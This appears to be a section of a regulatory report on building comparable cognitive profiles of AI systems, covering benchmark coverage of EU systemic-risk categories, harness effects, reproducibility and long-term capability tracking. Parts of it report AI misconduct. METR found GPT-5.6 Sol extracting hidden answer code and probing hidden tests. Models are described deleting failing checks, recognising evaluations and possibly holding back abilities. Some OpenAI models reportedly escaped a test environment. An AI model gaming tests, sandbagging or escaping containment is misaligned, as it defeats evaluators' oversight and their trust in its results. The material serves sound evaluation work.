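A regulator can also take the rows from the law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act. It lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. Providers who sign the Code must consider them when identifying a model's risks, but the Code does not require a separate test for each.

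Several of the capabilities correspond roughly to cognitive abilities: learning new tasks to learning, long-horizon planning to executive functions, and self-reasoning (which includes a model's ability to tell when it is being tested) to metacognition. Manipulation depends on social cognition. DeepMind's competition sought new tests for all four cognitive abilities, so an official who works from the Code will find the same gaps in the available tests.

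Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much of the list six well-known benchmarks cover. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the 194,955 questions, and the bias test BBQ supplied 30%. The others were BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The list the researchers used had 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Unlike the final Code, it omits the capacity to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and it combines misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one entry.

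A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every question and labelled it with the categories the question tested. To check its labels, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. It performed better than the other two models the researchers tried.

The last column below averages each category's share across the six benchmarks, so MMLU counts no more than the others. One question can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

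| Category | Type | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing text, images, audio and other media | Capability | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.4% |
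| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.78% |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Capability | 851 | 3.0% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Propensity | 813 | 0.16% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 | 0.93% |
| Controlling physical systems | Capability | 277 | 0.15% |
| Using tools, including computers | Capability | 191 | 0.14% |
| Learning new tasks | Capability | 169 | 0.13% |
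| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | Capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Pursuing its own goals, resisting changes to them or seeking power | Propensity | 15 | 0.10% |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 | 0.23% |
| Operating autonomously | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0% |
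| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |

Even the large numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, although the tested model may just lack the information. Most of the 9,502 questions on processing different media are plain text that mentions something visual, such as a geometry question that describes a diagram. Outside that category, the labeling model assigned only 2,194 capability labels, about one for every 89 questions.

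The figure for questions about using capabilities in harmful ways is hard to believe. Nearly all of these questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. The model assigned the harmful-use label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions, and the hallucination label to exactly the same number. It may have given both labels to almost any hard question.

The researchers estimated coverage of the Code's four specified risks, using their own judgement of which categories contribute to each. They put harmful manipulation at 88.2%, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at 1.7%, cyber offence at 0.8% and loss of control at 0.4%. The figure for manipulation is high because they included every question on hallucination and bias, and counted some questions more than once. Only 0.3% of the questions test the ability to manipulate, persuade or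 deceive. Loss of control is the risk that worries many safety researchers most, but 813 of the 844 questions on it fall under misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

The validation gives regulators little evidence about rare categories, including those with a count of zero. If the counts are right, the sample of 597 questions had only about a 5% chance of including any of the 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so the experts could hardly check whether the model recognised such questions. However, exam and common-sense questions are unlikely to test self-replication, and a few missed questions would not change the overall finding.

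The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests. They also left out SecureBio's biosecurity tests, although their survey shows that both OpenAI and Anthropic use them. They acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as METR and Apollo Research. The study is good evidence that these six benchmarks cannot support a systemic risk assessment, but it does not show that nobody tests for the missing capabilities. A regulator who finds an empty cell in a profile should first ask the provider whether a private test exists.

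Nobody seems to have published a later mapping that uses the final list, and new benchmarks have since appeared. Prandi and colleagues found 36,258 questions on reliability, but no benchmark that systematically checked whether a model gives the same answer on another day. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a set of 544 everyday prompts, released in November 2026, that checks whether models answer correctly every time. A small test built for the purpose may fill a cell better than thousands of questions that touch on it incidentally.

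### Gaps inside a full row

A row can look full and still leave out conditions an official cares about, and language is easy to miss. Burnell and colleagues require mastery of only one language to demonstrate reading comprehension, and treat the number of languages a system knows as part of its world knowledge. This is sensible for testing whether a system can understand language at all, but a system could get full marks for comprehension in English and misread a request in Maltese, and EU regulators are responsible for users of both. Regulators could repeat part of each test in several languages and report the results separately. Translation alone won't fix a test whose content is culturally narrow, such as BBQ, which Prandi and colleagues criticise for a mainly Western idea of bias.

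Long tasks are another common gap. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, the average score fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. The ranking of models changed as well:

| Model | Small rotas | Large rotas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 47.6 |

An official who had only the results for small rotas would choose the wrong model for a large one. The drop in performance might not be entirely due to planning, because a larger rota also requires a model to keep track of more information. Even the largest rota doesn't require a system to use other software, recover from errors or work for several days. Testing those abilities requires an interactive environment, which is much more expensive to build than a list of questions.

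Most tests also treat a system as finished. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in February 2026 that today's models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). He wants future systems to keep learning from experience. Current models can often learn something within a conversation, but Burnell and colleagues argue that a generally intelligent system should also retain it. To test this, evaluators could teach a system a new procedure and check whether it still knows it in a new session a week later. Once systems can do this reliably, a profile will describe a system only as it was on the day of the test, and two copies of the same model may need different profiles.

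A list of human abilities can leave out abilities that only machines have, such as copying themselves and running a thousand instances in parallel. The Code includes self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and mentions parallel operation as another possible source of risk. But it has no entry for attention, which is on DeepMind's list, so auditing against both lists is worth the small extra effort.

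### Reporting an untested ability as unknown

System A, from the start of this report, scored 4.1 for reasoning, 2.3 for planning and 1.2 for judging its own confidence, an average of 2.5. If the developer never runs the confidence test, the average of the other two scores is 3.2, and the system looks better because nobody measured its worst ability. Entering a zero for the missing score would also be wrong, since the system might be good at judging its confidence. The missing score could be anything from 0 to 5, so the true average could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8. That range is too wide to be of much use, which is a good reason to publish each score separately, with "unknown" for the missing one, and no average.

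If many other systems have taken the confidence test, a statistician can estimate System A's score from its other results. The regulator can then publish the score, labelled as an estimate. This doesn't work for an ability that nobody has tested in any system.

Recording why a score is unknown helps the regulator choose a remedy. If no test exists, someone has to design one. If a test exists but nobody has run it, the regulator can ask the provider to run it. If the test items were public, the evaluators need new ones, and if the model refused to answer them, the evaluators need a version of the model that does not refuse.

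Gaps in testing can also have legal consequences. Under the Code, a provider can skip independent external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from negligible differences. If none of those benchmarks measures planning, the new model could plan far better than the old one and still pass. The provider must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, but it is unlikely to know about a difference nobody has measured. Before accepting a claim that a model is similarly safe, the AI Office should ask for the coverage grid and treat any ability that neither model's tests covered as unknown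 for both.

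## Making results comparable between systems and testers

A regulator cannot compare two models' scores unless evaluators ran the tests in the same way, even if the tests covered every ability that matters to the decision. Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day because ARC Prize ran its benchmark on the model in two different harnesses.

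### What to fix and what to report

Official advice on test conditions is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and addresses outside evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the EU.

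The network distinguishes between judging a model's answers and getting the model to produce them. Evaluators should always judge answers with the same criteria and graders. They can vary how they obtain the answers to suit the purpose of the test, since instructions that suit one model may make another look weaker than it is.

The table lists the conditions that matter most for a cognitive profile.

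| Condition | What can go wrong | What to fix or report |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Two versions share a name, or a hosting company serves a compressed copy | Exact version, host, and whether safeguards are on |
| Harness | The software discards what the model has already worked out | Code version and full instructions |
| Tools | A calculator or web search hides a weakness | Every tool, including internet access |
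| Reasoning budget | A model usually does better when it can compute for longer | Effort setting, length limit and cost |
| Attempts | Extra attempts raise or lower the score, depending on the rule | Number of attempts and how they combine |
| Item format | The model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form | Format, any worked examples, and maximum answer length |
| Grader | Two graders mark the same answer differently | One grader and rubric for all systems, checked against human marks |
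| Rule-breaking | The model finds the answer key instead of solving the task | A definition, the number of cases, and the score under each way of treating them |
| Uncertainty | A small gap between two systems is due to luck | A range for each score, and what the range covers |

A system's score can change greatly with the number of attempts testers allow and the number that must succeed. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving each item on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per item, it scores about 30%. With five attempts, it scores 83% if it needs only one success and 16% if it needs at least three. The 83% is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying until something works, while the 16% is closer to what a hospital would care about.

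Profiles also need to define the uncertainty they report. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a guide to the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If one system gets 80 of 100 questions right, another gets 70, and both give the same answers on every run, the first is certainly better on those 100 questions. But if the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the gap on similar questions is 10 points plus or minus about 12, so the second system might be just as good. Each row in a profile describes an ability rather than performance on 100 particular questions, so it should report the uncertainty for the wider set.

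Repeated runs also matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. NIST compared two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent across repeats of the same question when the task used simple tables of data, but less consistent when it asked whether arguments were logically valid. According to the International Network, some variation remains even when a model is set to choose its most likely words, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

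For most of these conditions, the network asks evaluators to document and justify their choices but does not prescribe values, so two testers could follow its advice and still publish scores that are not comparable. NIST's second draft framework, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations design assessments around their own needs, which is sensible for a company choosing a product but makes comparison between organisations harder. A regulator that wants comparable profiles will have to set the values itself.

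### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used to test Astra on this set of unfamiliar games. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can still use earlier work. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning effort setting.

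| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The famous pair of scores differs in effort as well as harness, with 62.7% achieved at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. When both harnesses are run at maximum effort, the gap is still 36 points. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, though Astra did better with none than with a little, and it hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter. A regulator therefore can't correct for effort by adding the same number of points in every harness. A spending limit would not make the conditions equal either, because at maximum effort the Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $17,000.

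Journalists soon compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and admits that TNW's coverage repeated it without a warning. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, about eight times Sol's score rather than thirteen.

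The comparison with people also depends on conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who failed the level, so on hard levels it reflects the more successful players, not typical ones.

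It is also unclear which harness gives the model conditions closer to a person's. DeepMind's protocol calls for people and systems to have the same instructions and tools, but every human player also remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Under the Standard harness, the model loses that memory unless it writes a note, so the Provider Adapter is probably the fairer match in this respect. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

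### When a model breaks the rules

METR (2026), which tests frontier models, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to mark its work.

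The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The choice of rule changes what the score measures. Counting a cheat as a failure shows how often the model solved tasks honestly, but underestimates its ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved without cheating. Counting it as a success mixes the ability to do the work with the ability to exploit the test. When METR left cheats out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

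The 95% ranges do not include this uncertainty. An official who saw only the first row would think the horizon was very unlikely to exceed 40 hours, though the range in the second row extends far beyond that. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

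For a cognitive profile, counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default because it gives no credit for work the model didn't do. Evaluators should choose the rule before the test, when they don't yet know how it will affect the result. They should also publish the number of cheating cases, close the loopholes, and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat, so a different cheating rate in another harness does not necessarily mean that the model has changed. How often a model cheats is a propensity, so evaluators should report it alongside the profile rather than as part of it.

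### When two teams run the same tests

The study by Desai and colleagues, which found little separation between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, also provides a small test of whether two teams get the same results. It shared fourteen benchmarks and three models with HELM, an earlier benchmark project. The HELM team showed models a few worked examples before each question and had them choose the most likely next word each time. Desai and colleagues gave no examples and allowed more randomness in word choice.

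On ten of the benchmarks, the two teams' rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, where scores depended on whether models followed the answer format, the average was 0.25. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because with only three models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Desai and colleagues also identified the four format-sensitive benchmarks by their disagreement with HELM, so the low figure partly reflects how they chose that group. The teams must also have ranked the models differently on at least two of the other ten benchmarks, since the average would otherwise be higher than 0.74.

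The individual failures are more informative. On a bracket-matching test, one Llama model gave no answers that the software could mark. Some tests cut off answers after 25 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is enough for a model that has seen examples of short answers, but a model without examples may use up the limit on an introduction. On a multiple-choice test of whether two records describe the same thing, the smallest model scored 85% in HELM and 18% in the new study. HELM had tested the original Llama model, while Desai and colleagues tested a chat-trained version with almost the same name.

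The scores, as opposed to the rankings, typically differed by about 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice tests and 25 on the format-sensitive ones. Multiple-choice results are therefore easier for two testers to reproduce, but a profile with only multiple-choice items would leave out much of planning and social cognition. For other formats, testers can count unmarkable answers separately from wrong ones. If a tenth of a system's answers are unmarkable, its score reflects how well it follows the format as well as its ability.

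### Testing the model or the whole system

OpenAI argues for testing models as customers use them. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and another that summarises long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

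OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize later found a large effect with Astra, and has decided to report clearly labelled results from both harnesses.

The case for a standard harness is that it keeps the developer's software out of the comparison. If each company tests its model with its own settings, a gap between two scores may come from better memory management, which another company could copy in a month. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter keeps. And the developer's setup is only one of many in which people will use the model, since a business that builds a product on the model may use quite different software.

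Since every test needs some kind of harness, the practical choice is how much software to include, and a regulator should ask for two versions of each score:

- **A standard condition:** every system gets the same simple harness, tools, spending limit and number of attempts. The harness should retain earlier reasoning if every provider makes that possible, because otherwise the score describes a handicap that few users encounter.
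- **A best-effort condition:** evaluators, with the provider's help, look for the instructions, settings and tools that give the highest score within a published budget of money and staff time.

Suppose two invented systems, A and B, score 2.3 and 2.6 for planning in the standard condition, and 3.5 and 2.7 in the best-effort condition. B plans slightly better in plain software, but A has an ability that only appears with the right support. An official who wants to compare the systems under equal conditions should use the standard scores. An official who has to judge a claim that A cannot plan a complex operation needs the best-effort scores, and should remember that 3.5 is only the best anyone has managed so far.

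Evaluators have to put similar effort into both systems. If they spend three weeks on A and an afternoon on B, a gap in the results may reflect the difference in effort more than the systems themselves.

Evaluators also need to avoid choosing settings on the same questions used for the final score. Suppose they try ten configurations on 100 items, and every configuration has a true success rate of 50%. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. The International Network calls reusing questions in this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for choosing settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the reported result.

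That split leaves few items for the final score when a test is small. Of 200 planning items, only 40 to 60 would remain, and a 50% success rate on 60 items is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that evaluators with many items can use a smaller share for choosing settings. A regulator that wants a best-effort score for every ability should therefore plan for a larger battery from the start.

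### Contamination, tuning and test recognition

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If it affects only one of two systems, their scores can't be compared. The best check is to write new items of the same difficulty and compare a system's scores on the two sets. If a system gets 90% on the published items and 70% on the new ones, about 20 points of its original score probably came from contamination.

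The public and hidden test sets have to be equally difficult. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the hidden games used for the main leaderboard. The gap could mean that the public games leaked into training or that the hidden games are harder. Testing people on both sets, or rating the games' demands as ADeLe does, would help to distinguish these explanations.

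A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the items. It can train on questions in the same format, or pick the version of the model that scores best. It can also choose which result to advertise. OpenAI's launch page for Astra, for example, quotes the 99.9%. None of this is necessarily dishonest, since practising a type of problem can lead to real improvement. But the score then becomes a weaker predictor of performance on other types of problem, so evaluators should include some formats that no public benchmark uses.

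Some systems cheat during the test. The network's examples include searching for answers online, deleting checks that the work would fail, and finding solution files that the testers left behind. The network recommends disabling internet access unless a task needs it, isolating the test environment, and using a language model to scan the transcripts for cheating.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. A model that notices it is being evaluated might try harder than it would in ordinary use, or hold back an ability its developers would restrict. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

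Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the network recommends reporting any they find. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network considers measuring unspoken recognition an open research problem. A count of such remarks is therefore a minimum estimate of how often the model recognised a test. The count also can't show whether recognition changed the score, since a model may notice a test and answer as it would have otherwise.

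Testers can partly check whether recognising a test affects a system's results by presenting the same tasks in two ways, once as an obvious exam and once as ordinary work. If the system solves 60% of the tasks in the first form and 75% in the second, the lower figure underestimates what it can do. If the two results match, the system may perform the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. METR raises a related concern that a future model showing far less misconduct than Sol may have learned to evade detection. Similarly, a newer model that shows fewer signs of recognising tests may have learned to hide them.

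### Private items and independent testers

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a testing programme in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, outside experts can contribute datasets, and NIST tests every model on the same hidden data with the same scoring. The first phase covers models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. These subjects would fill few rows of a cognitive profile, and NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance elsewhere. But testing with shared hidden data and scoring could also work for planning or metacognition.

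A provider that runs the model on its own computers can record every private test question, unless the evaluators can make it switch off logging, as the European Commission can. The tested system could also gain access to private items. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Testers should keep the answers on a separate machine that the system cannot reach, and hold back some unused items in case the others leak.

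A tester's independence depends on the terms of its access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. But METR also received a version of the model without guardrails and could read its unedited reasoning. A tester with only an ordinary customer's access, which includes neither, might well have missed some of the cheating.

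Testing by a second body is the most direct check on all these conditions, and it is most useful when done in three steps. The second body should first re-mark the original transcripts, then run the same code on the same model, and finally build its own version of the test from the published description. If the scores diverge at re-marking, the graders disagree. If they first diverge when the code is rerun, the cause is chance or a change in how the provider serves the model. If they diverge only when the test is rebuilt, the description left out something important. The comparison between Desai and colleagues and HELM skipped the first two steps, so the researchers had to work backwards to find the causes.

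The first two steps are possible only if the original testers keep full records. The International Network recommends saving everything the model and the grader received and produced, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings. A regulator could require these records before accepting any profile.

The network also advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large difference may mean that the provider is serving a faulty copy of the model. This check is useful, but testers who look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up matching them. The second body should therefore write down its method in advance and finish its main run before it sees the first body's scores. If the two bodies still can't explain a gap between their results, the regulator should publish both scores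 and treat any difference between systems that is smaller than the gap as unproven.

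## Tracking progress over several years

When two testers can reproduce each other's scores, a regulator can fairly compare the systems on sale today. To decide whether a threshold needs revising, it also has to compare them with systems from several years ago. AI tests stop being useful too quickly for the regulator to do this by giving every new system the same test.

### Why a fixed test does not last

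According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and further improvement no longer shows. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, saturated in 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

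Those two percentages come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, and came out in June as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The rise is so large that the change of test hardly matters. Even if the best system of July 2025 had lost credit for three problems because of errors, its corrected score would have been only about 13%. But if the score had risen from 60% to 70%, nobody could have told whether systems had improved at mathematics or the marking had become more accurate.

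SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* relays a finding that scores on it rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describe the audit behind this decision. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

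The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole set had flawed tests. A model that always wrote correct code but had never seen the expected fixes could have lost up to about 16 points. A score close to 100% on such a benchmark is a reason to suspect memorisation. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" only in September, so anyone who tracked scores on it until then had half a year of doubtful entries to reconsider.

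Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, questions that software generates during testing, and private test sets under strict access controls. These make leaks less of a problem, but each new edition of a test may be easier or harder than the last.

### Putting two tests on one scale

Exam boards face the same difficulty every year and handle it by *equating*, which means using shared items or shared test-takers to put scores from two tests on one scale. In an example with invented scores, a regulator replaces an old planning battery with a new one and gives both to the same three systems.

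| System | Old battery | New battery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| G | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 2.87 | 2.27 | 0.6 |

On average, systems score 0.6 lower on the new battery than on the old one. If a new system, J, takes only the new battery and scores 4.1, its equivalent score on the old scale is about 4.1 + 0.6 = 4.7. An official who compared J's 4.1 directly with H's old score of 3.6 would see an improvement of 0.5 levels, but the actual improvement is about 1.1 levels.

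This calculation assumes that the units match, so that one level on the new battery is worth one level on the old. Suppose that F, G and H had instead scored 1.7, 2.2 and 2.5 on the new battery. The gaps between them would be half as wide as before, and the right conversion would be:

old score = 2 × new score − 1.4

J's 4.1 would then correspond to 6.8, but adding the mean difference would give only 4.8. Evaluators should therefore compare the spread of the shared systems' scores as well as their average. In the table the two spreads are nearly equal, and a conversion that adjusts for both average and spread gives J 4.8 instead of 4.7.

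A harder problem is that J scored well above all three shared systems, so the table doesn't show how the scales relate at its level. Between G and H, the old score rises by 0.6 while the new one rises by 0.4. If that ratio held at higher scores, J would stand at 5.4. New systems are often better than every older one, so the problem will recur unless the evaluators include the strongest available system each time they change the battery.

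Three other things can spoil the link:

- **Too few shared systems.** With differences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the 95% margin on the average is about 0.25 in either direction. After four changes of battery with the same margin, the total uncertainty would be about half a level, even if nothing else went wrong.
- **Contamination.** Had H memorised some of the old items and scored 4.5 on them, the mean difference would have been 0.9, and J would appear to stand at 5.0.
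- **A change in what the test measures.** If the old battery consists of short puzzles and the new one of week-long projects, the systems may change places, and no single conversion would be right for all of them.

Evaluators can also link the old and new batteries by including some of the old battery's private items in the new one. This works even for systems that no longer run, as long as their answers were saved, but items that stay in use for years have more time to leak.

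In principle, ADeLe should not need equating, because a demand level means the same thing in every battery. If the same system scored 0.6 lower on a new ADeLe battery, either the raters had applied the rubric differently or the new items were hard in some way that no rubric covers. A change of rater is one likely cause. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rater, and any successor first has to rate a set of the old items to show that its level 4 matches GPT-4o's.

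### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on a single statistical scale, so that it does not rely on any one test. If one model has results on benchmarks 1 and 2, and a later model has results on 2 and 3, their shared results on benchmark 2 link all three. The series can continue after a benchmark saturates and drops out of use, as long as enough models have results on both that benchmark and its successors.

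Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give these values for four leading models:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index shows the overall pace of progress well. Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That claim depends on the same assumption as the worked example, that a point near 130 represents as much progress as a point near 150. Nobody can check this directly, because an index point does not correspond to anything outside the index.

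Values for old models can also change between editions. Epoch's tables list o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. The difference equals only about ten days of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year, but if a law had set its limit at 142.5, o1 would have been below it in one edition and above it in the other.

For a regulator who wants a profile, the more serious limitation is that the index, like any single score, hides which abilities improved.

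### METR's time horizons

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures that length by a skilled person's working time, which is easy to understand. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320.

In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and a correction that lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, although none of the models had become worse. A 20% cut would lower the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256. At the pace METR was then reporting, that equals about a month of progress, which is small compared with the overall rise.

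The correction also affected the trend, which is easier to overlook, because it changed recent values most. Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the January figures, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months between the two models. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the earlier model's unchanged, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months.

The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate more than the correction does. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 89 days for a trend starting in 2024 and about 196 days for one starting in 2019. Over the following year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 17 at the first rate and less than 4 at the second. A regulator who uses the series to plan ahead should see both estimates.

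The required success rate also affects the measured trend. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's table from the month before listed Opus 4.5 at more than five hours. The two figures are compatible because a system that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. If a series switched from the 50% standard to the stricter one, it would show a drop in capability that had not occurred.

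The series has also reached the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The later result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. By mid-2026, the series could therefore show that horizons had become long but not how fast they were still growing. To extend it, METR needs tasks that take skilled people several days, and needs to know how long people take on them.

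### The OECD's ratings

The OECD relies on experts, who can consider abilities that have no good test. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* contains the only published ratings, which describe the state of the art in November 2024 on scales from 1 to 5.

| Ability | Rating | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models and social robots |
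| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

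The last column shows why these ratings could stay the same while AI changed a great deal. Each rating is for the best AI of any kind, so the creativity rating came from a system first described in 2017, while language models were typically at level 2. OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 on problem solving. Language models could rise a full level on either scale without changing the table. A separate series of ratings for language models would be more useful to a regulator of general-purpose AI.

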